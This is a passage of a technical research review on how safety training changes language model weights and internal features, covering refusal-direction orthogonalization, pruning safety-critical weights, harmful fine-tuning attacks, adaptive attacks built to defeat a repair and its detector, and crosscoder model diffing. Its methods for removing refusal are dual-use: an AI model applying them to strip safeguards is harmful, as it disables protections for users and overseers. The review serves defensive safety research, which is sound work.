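ΔW = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each piece multiplies the input's component along the direction *v* by the singular value σ and outputs the result along the direction *u*. The squared singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm, often called the energy. Dividing this total by the largest squared singular value gives the stable rank, which Labunets used as a rough count of directions.

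A ΔW with a single nonzero singular value of 2 and a ΔW with four nonzero singular values of 1 have the same Frobenius norm, but their stable ranks are 1 and 4. Ordinary rank counts every nonzero singular value, however small, so it is nearly useless for full fine-tuning, which changes almost every direction a little.

### A small change can be enough

Weight orthogonalization shows how misleading size can be. To stop a matrix from writing along the refusal direction *r̂*, it adds ΔW = −*r̂r̂*ᵀW. Since *r̂* has length 1, the norm of this change equals the length of *r̂*ᵀW, the part of the matrix that writes along *r̂*. If a matrix with 4,096 output dimensions spreads its energy evenly, each direction holds 1/4,096 of the energy, and

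‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F = 1/√4,096 = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

Llama 3 8B has a residual stream of this width, and removing one direction from it almost eliminated refusal. The exact percentage varies because real matrices don't spread their energy evenly, but the edit is small.

Orthogonalization removes all of the matrix's output along *r̂*. Random noise of the same size as this weight change would alter that output by only about 1.6%, because only about 1/64 of the noise's norm lies along *r̂*.

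The size of a weight change made by training is an equally poor guide to its effect. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B models further safety training and measured the norm of each weight change, ΔW. In most layers, LoRA produced larger changes than full fine-tuning, yet it damaged general abilities less. With full fine-tuning, mixing ordinary instructions into the safety data made the update much larger and the protection weaker. On one set of jailbreaks, attacks on Qwen succeeded 0.05% of the time after training on safety data alone and 16.25% of the time after training on the mixture.

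### A change that acts on unsafe inputs

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, gave an early account of what the weight difference does. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with something to perform it on. This imitates requests such as "design a cycle", which is harmless, and "design a bomb", which is harmful. They first taught the models to follow instructions, then trained them to answer unsafe combinations with a single "null" token, which stood for a refusal. They defined ΔW as the change in an MLP's first matrix during this last stage.

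A few singular directions of the weight difference ΔW accounted for most of its effect, and they responded far more strongly to unsafe inputs than to safe ones. Suppose ΔW = 3*uv*ᵀ, with *u* = *v* = (0, 1). ΔW adds nothing to the output for a safe input (2, 0), which has no component along *v*, but it adds (0, 3) for an unsafe input (2, 1), whose component along *v* is 1. ΔW also tended to change the output in directions that the original matrix barely used, so the unsafe inputs ended up in a separate cluster.

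To test this causally, they moved the weights along the line

W(α) = W + αΔW

where α = 0 gives the model before safety training and α = 1 the model after it. As α increased, the clusters moved further apart. Above 1, a model with supervised safety training became more robust to jailbreaks without getting worse on safe inputs. In the example, α = 2 would add (0, 6) to the unsafe input and still nothing to the safe one.

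The same mechanism explains why some jailbreaks work. Successful jailbreaks activated ΔW about as little as safe inputs did. If a jailbroken version of the unsafe input were (2, 0.1), ΔW would add only (0, 0.3), and even doubling ΔW might not produce a refusal.

The small number of directions may partly result from the experimental design. Every refusal in the artificial language was the same token, and Labunets later found that repeated opening tokens make the changes from refusal training more concentrated. For Llama 2 and Llama 3, Jain and colleagues compared pretrained models with chat models, so the differences include everything the models learned about following instructions as well as safety.

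### Sparse weights that matter for safety

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the safety-critical parts of two finished models, the Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They estimated how much setting each weight to zero would change the loss on refusals and, separately, on ordinary helpful answers. They then singled out the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for helpful answers.

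Setting less than 3% of the weights to zero raised the attack success rate of the 7B model close to 100%, while its average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions within each matrix was also enough. Preserving accuracy required separating safety from helpfulness. Removing the single direction that mattered most for refusals, without checking whether it also mattered for other answers, reduced accuracy to 38%.

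These percentages describe the finished weights, not ΔW. A weight can be vital for refusal even if safety training never changed it, for instance because it helps encode the meaning of the request.

Wei and colleagues suggest sparsity as an internal measure of how brittle a model's safety is. Supporting this would require showing that models with less sparse safety weights keep their refusals longer, and they studied only one model family. Their fine-tuning test also suggests that the measure is limited. They froze the most safety-critical weights and trained the rest on ordinary instructions. After training on 10 examples, the attack success rate was 23% with 67% of all weights frozen and 53% with none frozen. After 100 examples, the rates were 89% and 94%. Fine-tuning can apparently bypass the original weights, as it did when Lee and colleagues froze whole layers.

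Later work supports the idea that safety training acts mostly through particular parts of the network. In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), copying MLP matrices from safety-trained models into their counterparts without safety training transferred refusal much better than copying attention matrices. But the effects were not additive, and copying a selected subset of MLP blocks could work better than copying all of them. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that the relative weight changes from one safety-training method were also concentrated in the MLPs, particularly in the deeper layers, although the MLP matrices that write to the residual stream changed relatively little.

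A weight change can be local because it uses mechanisms the model already has. *SafeEvo* (2026) proposes a training method based on this idea. The method identifies a refusal circuit in a base model's MLPs and lets safety training change only the neurons in that circuit. If base models already contain such circuits, a small ΔW may show only that safety training had little to add.

### How much of the alignment update remains?

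Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, proposed a measurement that bears more directly on durability. They call the weight change from safety training ΔW_align and the change from later fine-tuning ΔW_ft. They take the top *k* output directions of ΔW_align as the safety subspace and write Proj_k for the operation that keeps only the part of a matrix in that subspace. They then compute

R_align = ‖Proj_k(ΔW_align)‖_F / ‖ΔW_align‖_F

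R_ft = ‖Proj_k(ΔW_align + ΔW_ft)‖_F / ‖ΔW_align + ΔW_ft‖_F

R_align is the share of the total change that lies in the safety subspace before fine-tuning, and R_ft is the share afterwards. A ratio R_ft/R_align near 1 means the safety subspace is about as prominent after fine-tuning as before.

Researchers trained four versions of Llama 2 7B on between 22,500 and 65,600 safety preference examples, then fine-tuned each on GSM8K math problems. The ratio fell below 1 in every case, and the models with lower ratios lost more safety. The relationship was clearest for small values of *k*. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 33% for the model trained on the fewest safety examples and 15% for the one trained on the most.

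This is some evidence that the ratio tracks lost safety, but we can't conclude much more from four models trained with increasing amounts of the same data. More safety data could have raised both the ratio and robustness without one causing the other.

The ratio also doesn't show whether fine-tuning undid anything. Suppose ΔW_align has singular values of 3 and 1, and *k* = 1. Then R_align is 3/√10, about 0.95. The table shows three possible effects of fine-tuning.

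| Effect of fine-tuning | Strength in the safety direction | Strength in the other direction | R_ft | R_ft/R_align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds to the other direction | 3 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Cancels most of the safety direction | 0.75 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Reverses the safety direction | −3 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the safety update is intact but makes up a smaller share of a larger total. In the second, three quarters of the update is gone, but the ratio is the same. In the third, an extreme case, the ratio stays at 1 because a norm does not depend on sign. Measuring the signed component along the original update would distinguish all three.

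#### Strengthening the top directions

The more convincing part of the work is an intervention. Perin and colleagues found that the top six directions of each matrix's ΔW_align were enough to reproduce the aligned model's safety to within one percentage point. Their method, low-rank extrapolation (LoX), strengthens these directions before anyone fine-tunes the model:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW_align + αProj_k(ΔW_align)

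With α = 1.25, the six directions become 2.25 times as strong as before. The table shows the attack success rate after further fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca instructions | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly instructions | 52% | 7% |
| Examples that give the model an obedient identity | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| Harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

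(The GSM8K figure without LoX is 11% here and 15% in the earlier experiment, although both concern the model with the most safety data.)

After GSM8K fine-tuning, math accuracy was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without it, so the model could still learn the new task. The simplest explanation for the extra robustness is that the same amount of fine-tuning has a larger safety change to undo. Perin and colleagues also found that the strengthened model sits in a flatter region, where small changes to the weights do less damage to safety. In either case, the robustness comes from strengthening six existing directions in each matrix, not from spreading safety over more directions.

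### Are the top directions specific to safety?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) provide the main qualification to this account in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They studied five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters, using both the full weight difference between base and aligned models and the difference made by training on safe answers alone. They fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers and measured how much of each new update lay in the top directions of the earlier weight difference.

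Whether the fine-tuning data were useful or harmful, the alignment directions held about the same share of energy as a random subspace of the same size would. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 40 random directions would hold about 1% of the energy. Harmful fine-tuning therefore didn't seem to target the alignment directions. This fits poorly with Perin and colleagues' hypothesis that fine-tuning counteracts the top directions. But it is compatible with the falling ratio they reported, because that ratio can also fall when an update adds to the other directions.

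The top directions still mattered for behaviour. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of an update in these directions, it had a larger effect than an equally large part in random directions. But this was true of both kinds of training, with mathematics updates improving mathematical performance more and harmful updates increasing harm more. They conclude that the model is generally sensitive to these directions.

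They also tried to use the top alignment directions as a filter. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update that lay in those directions. Harmfulness fell about as quickly as when they removed random directions, but mathematics accuracy fell faster. The overlap between harmful updates and safety updates was never the highest among the pairs they compared and was sometimes the lowest, so harmful fine-tuning does not simply reverse safety training.

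These results are strong evidence against treating the top directions of ΔW as a safety module that a defender can protect separately. They are weaker evidence against a much smaller safety subspace. The smallest subspace in the projection tests contained 1% of the possible directions, or 40 in a matrix of width 4,096, while Perin and colleagues needed only six. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) starts from the overlap between safety and general learning, and tries to separate them by changing how the weights are represented.

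The number of directions also varies within a model. *LSSF* (2026) estimates how many directions each matrix needs to keep its safety information. At one setting, two attention matrices in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B differed by more than 30 percentage points in the share of directions kept, a difference that an average over the whole model would hide.

### Rank depends on how the model was trained

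Full fine-tuning can produce updates with many directions even when the task needs only one. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. When they updated all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the stable rank of ΔW was between about 40 and 100 in most layers. The same model trained with rank-one LoRA, which allows a single direction per matrix, became about as safe as the fully fine-tuned model and kept more of its reasoning ability.

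A stable rank of 100 is high compared with one, but a square matrix of random noise with 4,096 rows would have a stable rank of about 1,000. The full updates were therefore fairly concentrated, but they contained many directions that refusal did not require. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that changes in these directions caused the loss of reasoning ability.

When a model is trained with LoRA, the rank of ΔW depends mostly on a training setting. Mou and colleagues trained safety adapters with ranks from 4 to 20, and the number of non-negligible singular values always equaled the rank they had chosen.

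These results don't show whether the high-rank version is more durable, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman deliberately left out jailbreaks. The useful experiment would be to train the same model on the same refusals, once at rank one and once with full fine-tuning, and then subject both versions to direction removal and harmful fine-tuning.

The rank of each matrix also doesn't give the number of refusal directions in the residual stream. If 32 layers each receive a rank-one update, the updates could all write along one shared direction or along 32 different ones. A ΔW with a stable rank of 100 might contain 99 directions that affect tone, format or length, and one that affects refusal. To relate rank to the number of refusal directions, researchers would have to compare output directions across layers and test which of them control refusal.

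### Removing the strongest parts of a harmful update

The same analysis applies to updates that destroy refusal. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on harmful examples, decomposed each ΔW into its singular directions, and removed the two with the largest singular values. In four models, refusal returned to between 76% and 100% wherever the attack had worked. Removing two random directions never brought it above 26%. This control is weak, however, because random directions contain much less of the update's energy.

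The result suggests that a short harmful fine-tune damages refusal mostly through a very simple change. But these attacks all trained only the attention matrices, for three epochs (passes through the data). On Llama 3.1 8B, the repair restored 99% of the original refusal rate after an attack of this kind. It restored only 74% when the attack also trained the MLP matrices, and 35% when training lasted eight epochs, though neither change was an attempt to defeat the repair.

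Lee and colleagues also tested attacks designed with the repair in mind. In one, training penalized concentrated updates, so the change spread almost evenly over the 16 directions the adapter allowed. The table compares three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, each using 100 harmful examples.

| Attack | Average norm of ΔW | Energy in the top two directions | Refusal after the attack | Refusal after removing the top two |
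|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, five epochs | 0.61–0.62 | 60–61% | 0% | 26–66% |
| Spread over many directions | 0.23 | 15% | 0–2% | 0% |
| Another adaptive attack | 0.22–0.23 | 41% | 2–6% | 72–94% |

Size is again a poor guide, since updates with little more than a third of the ordinary attack's norm removed refusal almost as completely. Concentration is a better guide but not a reliable one, because the ordinary attack was the most concentrated of the three, yet the repair worked better on the attack in the bottom row. The size of what remains after the repair doesn't explain the results either. A rough calculation from the averages gives the remainder a norm of about 0.39 for the ordinary attack and 0.21 for the spread one, but only the model with the larger remainder recovered some refusal.

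The researchers then tested whether a defender could predict from the shape of an update that the repair would fail. They calibrated a detector on 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama, allowing false alarms on 5% of them. It detected the spread attack easily, because no harmless update was nearly as even. But it flagged only 3 of 14 failed repairs, and 10 of the 11 it missed were ordinary fine-tunes.

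When the training data mixed harmful examples with a useful task, removing four directions restored refusal to at least 98% in all nine cases. The singular values didn't predict how many directions had to be removed. With the fewest directions removed that restored refusal, the models kept 98% of their improvement in predicting the task's answers, but only 28% of their improvement in the wording of the answers they wrote.

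### No "before" model for safety pretraining

All these measurements compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Safety pretraining leaves no separate version from just before safety training, because the model learns from the safety data while it learns everything else. Subtracting the random initial weights would give a ΔW that includes what the model learned about grammar and facts as well as safety.

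Subtracting a separately pretrained ordinary model doesn't work either. For two matrices A and B,

‖A − B‖_F² = ‖A‖_F² + ‖B‖_F² − 2⟨A, B⟩

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the matrices are unrelated and equally large, that last term is close to zero, and the relative difference is √2, or about 141%. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports this value for the initial weights of Pythia models with 160 million parameters that differed in their random seeds. Any effect of safety data would disappear in a difference of that size.

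Two models that behave identically can still have weights that are far apart, because the order of the neurons inside an MLP is arbitrary. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping the neurons, along with the weights that read from them, leaves the output unchanged. The difference between the original and swapped matrices has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so its norm is 2. The original matrix has norm √2, so the relative norm of the difference is 2/√2 = √2.

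Using the same seed for both runs would not solve the problem. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice, with the same initial weights and the same data in the same order. The original model and the two repeats were barely more alike in which jailbreaks worked on them than models trained with different seeds. If small numerical differences between computers can have this effect, changing the data can too.

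#### Branches from a shared checkpoint

A valid comparison starts from one partly trained model and continues its training in two ways. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) created suitable models in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six copies of an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint taken after about 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web text, mathematics, or safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques. All six then received the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization.

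After supervised fine-tuning, the safety branch refused no more harmful requests than the web branch. But during preference optimization on general data, the web branch's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety branch's by 24.0. The weights must therefore have differed in a way that the refusal rate after fine-tuning did not show. The protection depended on the safety text coming last, and it nearly vanished when the 500 million tokens followed about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining.

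Researchers could look for that difference by subtracting the shared checkpoint's weights from each branch's weights. The web branch would show how far 500 million tokens of web text move the weights, and the other branches would show whether safety text produces a larger or more widely spread change. No one seems to have published this measurement for these or any other safety-pretrained models. It would also cover only safety text added late in training, so the SafeLM recipe, which includes safety data from the first token, would still have no baseline.

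Researchers should check that two public checkpoints share a history before trusting the pair. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* describes how to do this with the embeddings of tokens that never occur in the training data. Training only shrinks these embeddings, so they keep almost exactly their initial direction and can be used to identify the initial weights.

#### Comparing later updates

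The other option is to compare how later training changes each model's pretrained weights. Researchers could give a safety-pretrained model and an ordinary one the same post-training, compute ΔW for each, and compare the norms and stable ranks. They could do the same for the harmful fine-tuning that removes refusal. Reordering the neurons changes the entries of ΔW but not its singular values, so these statistics remain comparable even when the two models' directions can't be compared.

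If post-training brings both models to the same refusal rate but changes the safety-pretrained model's weights less, that would suggest that part of its refusal mechanism was already in place. It would not show that the mechanism is durable. Better evidence of durability would be that harmful fine-tuning needs a larger update to remove refusal from the safety-pretrained model than from the other model. Researchers would have to try several kinds of attack, since Lee and colleagues removed refusal from the same model with updates of very different sizes.

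They would also need several pretraining runs for each recipe. Across 150 models, Chang and colleagues found that the pretraining data explained 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks succeeded, the particular pretraining run 32%, and the random order of the post-training examples the remaining 19%.

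## Comparing internal features between models

Model diffing compares the internal features of two models, because a difference in weights doesn't show what the changed weights represent. The simplest comparison uses one direction from each model. More elaborate ones learn a dictionary of thousands of features and separate those shared by both models from those found in only one. For safety pretraining, the aim would be to find out whether the features that cause refusal exist before post-training.

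### Transferring one direction

A moderate cosine similarity between two directions can be misleading, because one may substitute for the other fairly well when added but poorly when removed. If their cosine similarity is *c*, removing one from an activation that lies along the other leaves 1 − *c*² of the activation's component along that direction. This is 19% at *c* = 0.9, 75% at 0.5, and 96% at 0.2. Adding a vector of length 10 along one direction supplies 10*c* units along the other, or 5 units at *c* = 0.5.

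A transfer test applies one model's direction to another model and measures the effect on behaviour. Du and colleagues ran this test with the three versions of Llama 3.1 8B discussed earlier. The table shows the share of prompts that the Instruct model refused.

| Direction applied to the Instruct model | Harmful prompts refused after removal | Harmless prompts refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
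| None | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| The Instruct model's own | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| From the version with supervised fine-tuning only | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| From the base model | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Forward transfer, from the base model to the Instruct model, therefore failed. Removing the base direction also failed in the supervised version, which still refused 99% of harmful prompts. But adding the direction made that version refuse 85% of harmless prompts, compared with 59% in the base model. Du and colleagues suggest that the supervised version is easily pushed into refusing, and that preference optimization reduced this tendency in the Instruct model.

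The comparison can't isolate the effect of preference optimization, though, because the supervised model, Tulu 3, is not an earlier stage of Meta's Instruct model. A different organization trained it from the same base. The partial transfer between the two is more interesting as a result, since separate post-training efforts produced directions similar enough that removing one model's direction cut the other's refusals by almost two thirds.

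Forward transfer was just as poor in Gemma 2 9B, where removing the base direction lowered refusal only from 98% to 87%. Qwen1.5 0.5B was an exception, as removing the base direction lowered its refusal from 85% to 13%, while removing its own direction lowered it to 4%. However, adding the base direction was much less effective than adding its own (27% against 68%).

As a comparison, Du and colleagues computed a truthfulness direction from true and false statements. In Llama, probes trained on the base model classified the Instruct model's activations about as accurately as probes trained on the Instruct model, within 4 percentage points on all six datasets. The base model's direction also steered the Instruct model as well as the Instruct model's own direction did. Post-training had therefore not made the two models' activations incomparable in general.

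Prompt format may explain some of the contrast. The truthfulness direction came from plain statements, while the refusal prompts used a different chat format for each version of Llama. The selected refusal vectors also came from different token positions, the fourth from last in the base model and the last in the Instruct model. In Gemma, both vectors came from the last token at the same layer and transfer still failed, so token position is not the whole explanation.

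Du and colleagues also state that a chat model's direction can control refusal in its base model (backward transfer). They credit this finding to earlier work by Kissane and colleagues and report no scores of their own. If this holds generally, base models can already produce refusals in response to the chat model's direction, even when their own difference in means gives a different direction.

### Sparse autoencoders

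A sparse autoencoder can separate features that a difference in means mixes together, and it needs no labels. The encoder first computes a strength for every feature,

*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features' directions *d*ⱼ,

*ĥ* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*_dec

Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features. The dictionary usually has several times more features than the activation has entries, but only a few should be active at once. For example, a dictionary might contain (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation (3, 4) from the first two features with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone with strength 5. Using the third alone gives a smaller penalty because the total strength is 5 instead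 of 7.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the features that cause refusal in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they took the ten features closest to the refusal direction. They estimated how much each affected the first token of the answer, and kept the 20 with the largest effects. Reversing these features made the models comply with harmful requests, usually with only small losses in reasoning ability.

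The researchers repeated the search for each of seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama were in the top 20 for every category. Suppressing these shared features stopped refusal more effectively than suppressing the features specific to a category, even within that category. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that refusal features have a shared core.

Yeo and colleagues interpret the common features as refusal features and the others as harm features that activate them. Suppressing the harm features weakened the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a random set 100 times as large weakened them by 5% and 19%.

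They also compared plainly harmful requests with versions reworded to look innocent. When the model did not refuse the reworded version, the refusal features were 73% weaker in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama than for the plain version. When it did refuse, they were only 18% and 10% weaker.

This suggests that the refusal features track the model's behavior more closely than a general harm probe does. The researchers also trained classifiers on plain requests and tested whether these classifiers grouped successful jailbreaks with the harmless requests that the model answers. A classifier using only the refusal features did so for 85% of the jailbreaks in Gemma and 66% in Llama, compared with 52% and 3% for one using the whole activation. A classifier based on refusal features could help monitor refusal during fine-tuning, where ordinary harm probes often still detect harm after the model has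 stopped refusing.

The search can't show how many components refusal has, because it excluded features that were not close to the known refusal direction. Feature edits also need careful controls. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized* (2026) points out that an edit can seem precise just because it barely changes the model. The paper proposes comparing feature edits with ordinary steering both at an equal effect on the target behaviour and at an equal size of change.

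Yeo and colleagues applied autoencoders trained on base models to chat models. The directions that cause refusal in the chat models were therefore already useful for describing the base models' activations, which suggests that post-training reuses existing features. However, one of Llama's refusal features seems to concern compliance and approval. In a base model, such a feature could be active when someone in a story grants permission, without ever causing the model to decline a request.

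### One dictionary for two models

Researchers can apply a base model's autoencoder to its chat version to see which features become more or less active. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues go further by fine-tuning the autoencoder on the new model and checking which features change.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models from the start. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper* describes it as essentially a sparse autoencoder trained on the two models' activations joined end to end. The procedure has four steps:

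1. Run the same text through both models and record an activation from each, *h*_base and *h*_chat.
2. Encode both activations together, which gives each feature a single strength *f*ⱼ.
3. Reconstruct each model's activation separately. Feature *j* contributes *f*ⱼ*d*ⱼ,base to one and *f*ⱼ*d*ⱼ,chat to the other.
4. Train to reduce both reconstruction errors and a penalty, the sum of *f*ⱼ(‖*d*ⱼ,base‖ + ‖*d*ⱼ,chat‖) over all features.

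A feature counts as the same in both models if it is active on the same inputs, even if it points in different directions. To classify it, researchers compare the lengths of its two decoder vectors:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖*d*_chat‖ − ‖*d*_base‖) / max(‖*d*_chat‖, ‖*d*_base‖)]

If both vectors have length 2, Δ is 0.5 and the feature is shared. If the base vector has length 0, Δ is 1 and the feature is chat-only. If the chat vector has length 0, Δ is 0 and the feature is base-only. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses the ranges 0.4 to 0.6 for shared features, 0.9 to 1 for chat-only and 0 to 0.1 for base-only.

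Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between 4,000 and 5,000 features were specific to each model, and most of these had no obvious meaning. Almost all the shared features pointed in similar directions in both models, but a few thousand did not. The researchers suspect that Claude 3 Sonnet uses those concepts in a new way.

### Shared features that look new

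Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed two ways the training penalty can make a shared feature look specific to the chat model. The small number of model-specific features therefore may not mean that fine-tuning adds a short list of new concepts.

The first is called complete shrinkage. The penalty grows with the length of each decoder vector, so it can shrink a weak one to zero. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and contributes 2 units to the chat model's activation and 1 unit to the base model's. For each model, the crosscoder minimizes (*c* − *d*)² + λ*d*, where *c* is the feature's contribution and *d* is the length of its decoder vector. The minimum is at *d* = *c* − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 2, the chat length is 1 and the base length is 0. The feature therefore appears chat-only, although it contributes half as much to the base model as to the chat model. The base model's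 1 unit becomes reconstruction error.

The second is latent decoupling. If both models represent a concept equally, the crosscoder can use one shared feature with two vectors of length 1, for a penalty of 2. It can also use a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same text, with a penalty of 1 each. The total penalty is the same, so it does not favour the shared description. The diff may then show that the chat model lost one feature and gained another when nothing changed.

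The researchers propose a check called latent scaling. For a supposedly chat-only feature, they find the multiple β of its chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations. They then find the multiple that best fits the chat model's activations, and divide β by it. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.5. Repeating the calculation on the reconstruction errors detects shrinkage, and doing so on the reconstructions detects decoupling.

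They also recommend changing the training method. A BatchTopK crosscoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text and doesn't penalize vector length, so training doesn't push weak vectors to zero. Splitting a shared concept into two features is also discouraged, because it wastes one of the limited number of features kept.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared the two methods on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Most of the 3,176 features that the original method labelled chat-only failed the latent-scaling check, while most of BatchTopK's chat-only features passed.

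They then tested whether chat-only features affect behaviour by adding groups of them to the base model's activations and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far this closed the gap between the next-token predictions produced from the base activations and the chat model's own. For BatchTopK, the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 features closed 50% of the gap near the start of the answer, and the other half closed 6%. For the original method, ranking features by Δ did not identify the important ones.

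Several of the chat-only features relate to refusal. One activates on requests for harmful instructions. Another activates strongly on a statement of dislike for French people but not at all on a question about building a bomb. They seem to separate different reasons for refusing, but the experiment measured chat behaviour in general and did not test whether these features cause refusals.

About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on chat template tokens. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at only these tokens closed the gap about as well as the best half of the features did. A comparison that omitted the template would therefore miss much of what post-training changed.

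Crosscoders have other problems. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on more inputs than shared features and to respond to several unrelated things. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that, over full answers, the part of the activation their crosscoders failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much chat behaviour as the learned features did.

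A crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that is active in new situations, which is its most important limitation for studying refusal. A base model might use a direction for crimes in news reports, and its chat version might also use it when a user asks for help with a crime. Because each crosscoder feature has one activation strength shared by both models, the crosscoder may create a chat-only feature for these requests, even though the base model already had the direction.

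### Different effects of alignment methods

A diff also depends on which post-training method the chat model received. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and SmolLM3 3B, using versions of the same preference dataset. They then trained probes to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones.

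| Method | What the model learns from | Linear separability of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | Single answers marked good or bad | Highest |
| GRPO | Groups of answers to the same prompt | Raised, but less than KTO |
| PPO | Scores for the model's own answers | About the same |
| SimPO | Pairs of answers | About the same |
| DPO | Pairs of answers, relative to a reference model | Lower in Llama and Qwen |
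| ORPO | Pairs of answers, combined with supervised fine-tuning | Lower in Llama and Qwen |

Their crosscoders suggest different causes for the two declines. Features shared with the starting model tended to rotate under DPO and to weaken under ORPO. For example, a feature that changes from (2, 0) to (0, 2) rotates by 90° without changing length, while one that changes from (2, 0) to (1, 0) weakens. The length-based measure Δ would detect only the second change. Under KTO, most features were also shared, but separability improved.

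Rotation alone doesn't explain the decline under DPO, because the researchers trained new probes for each model, and a new probe can detect a feature whose direction has changed. SimPO used the same answer pairs as DPO and left separability nearly unchanged, which weakens their other suggestion that optimizing directly on pairs of answers harms the representation.

Lower separability doesn't necessarily mean worse answers, either. Llama's average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose slightly from 6.33 to 6.45 with DPO. With ORPO it fell to 2.12, so the lower separability there may just reflect damage to the model.

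The autoencoder results are less reliable. The paper gives the dictionary size as 4,096, yet the Llama feature it analyses is number 15,132. It also reports that a median activation fell by 400%, which is impossible for a quantity that can't be negative.

The experiment is weak evidence about how DPO or KTO affects the durability of refusal, because it concerns general preferences rather than refusal, includes no causal interventions, and starts from models that had already received instruction training. But it is a reason not to treat post-trained models as one class, since methods with similar conversation scores can change internal features differently, and the same method can have different effects in different models. If a safety-pretrained model received KTO and its control received DPO, a researcher comparing their features could mistake the effects of post-training for those of pretraining.

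### What a diff could show about safety pretraining

No published study seems to compare the internal features of a safety-pretrained model with those of a matched control. The closest study found is *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026), which compares autoencoder features in a vision-language model before and after safety-oriented fine-tuning. That model received its safety training after pretraining, so the study doesn't test the effect of safety pretraining.

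It would be useful to train one crosscoder on a safety-pretrained base model and its post-trained version, and another on an ordinarily pretrained base model and its version with the same post-training. If safety pretraining had already created the refusal features, the first pair should have more shared refusal features and fewer chat-only ones than the second. Researchers would need to use BatchTopK or latent scaling, since shrinkage could otherwise make weak refusal features in either base model appear to be absent.

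A crosscoder could also compare the two base models directly, even though they share no axes, because it matches features by the text that activates them. However, a feature specific to one model might have no influence on refusal. In SafeLM, for example, it might only predict the safety tag.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to track features across checkpoints of one pretraining run. Applying this method to the published checkpoints of a safety-pretrained model could show when features for harm and refusal first appear, and whether they appear together.

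None of these diffs would by itself show that the model uses the features to refuse, or that its refusals are hard to remove. Suppose a safety-pretrained model has twelve refusal features and its control has four. If all twelve have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with one direction, removing that direction leaves only 19% of each feature's squared norm, so the extra features would offer little protection.

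To test this, researchers could suppress the shared refusal features in the finished chat models and check whether refusal falls more than it does after an equally large change to other features. They could also add the features to harmless prompts in the base model. If the base model then refused, the features would already be linked to refusal before post-training. To measure durability, researchers would have to remove directions from both models or fine-tune them, then check whether the remaining features still cause refusal.
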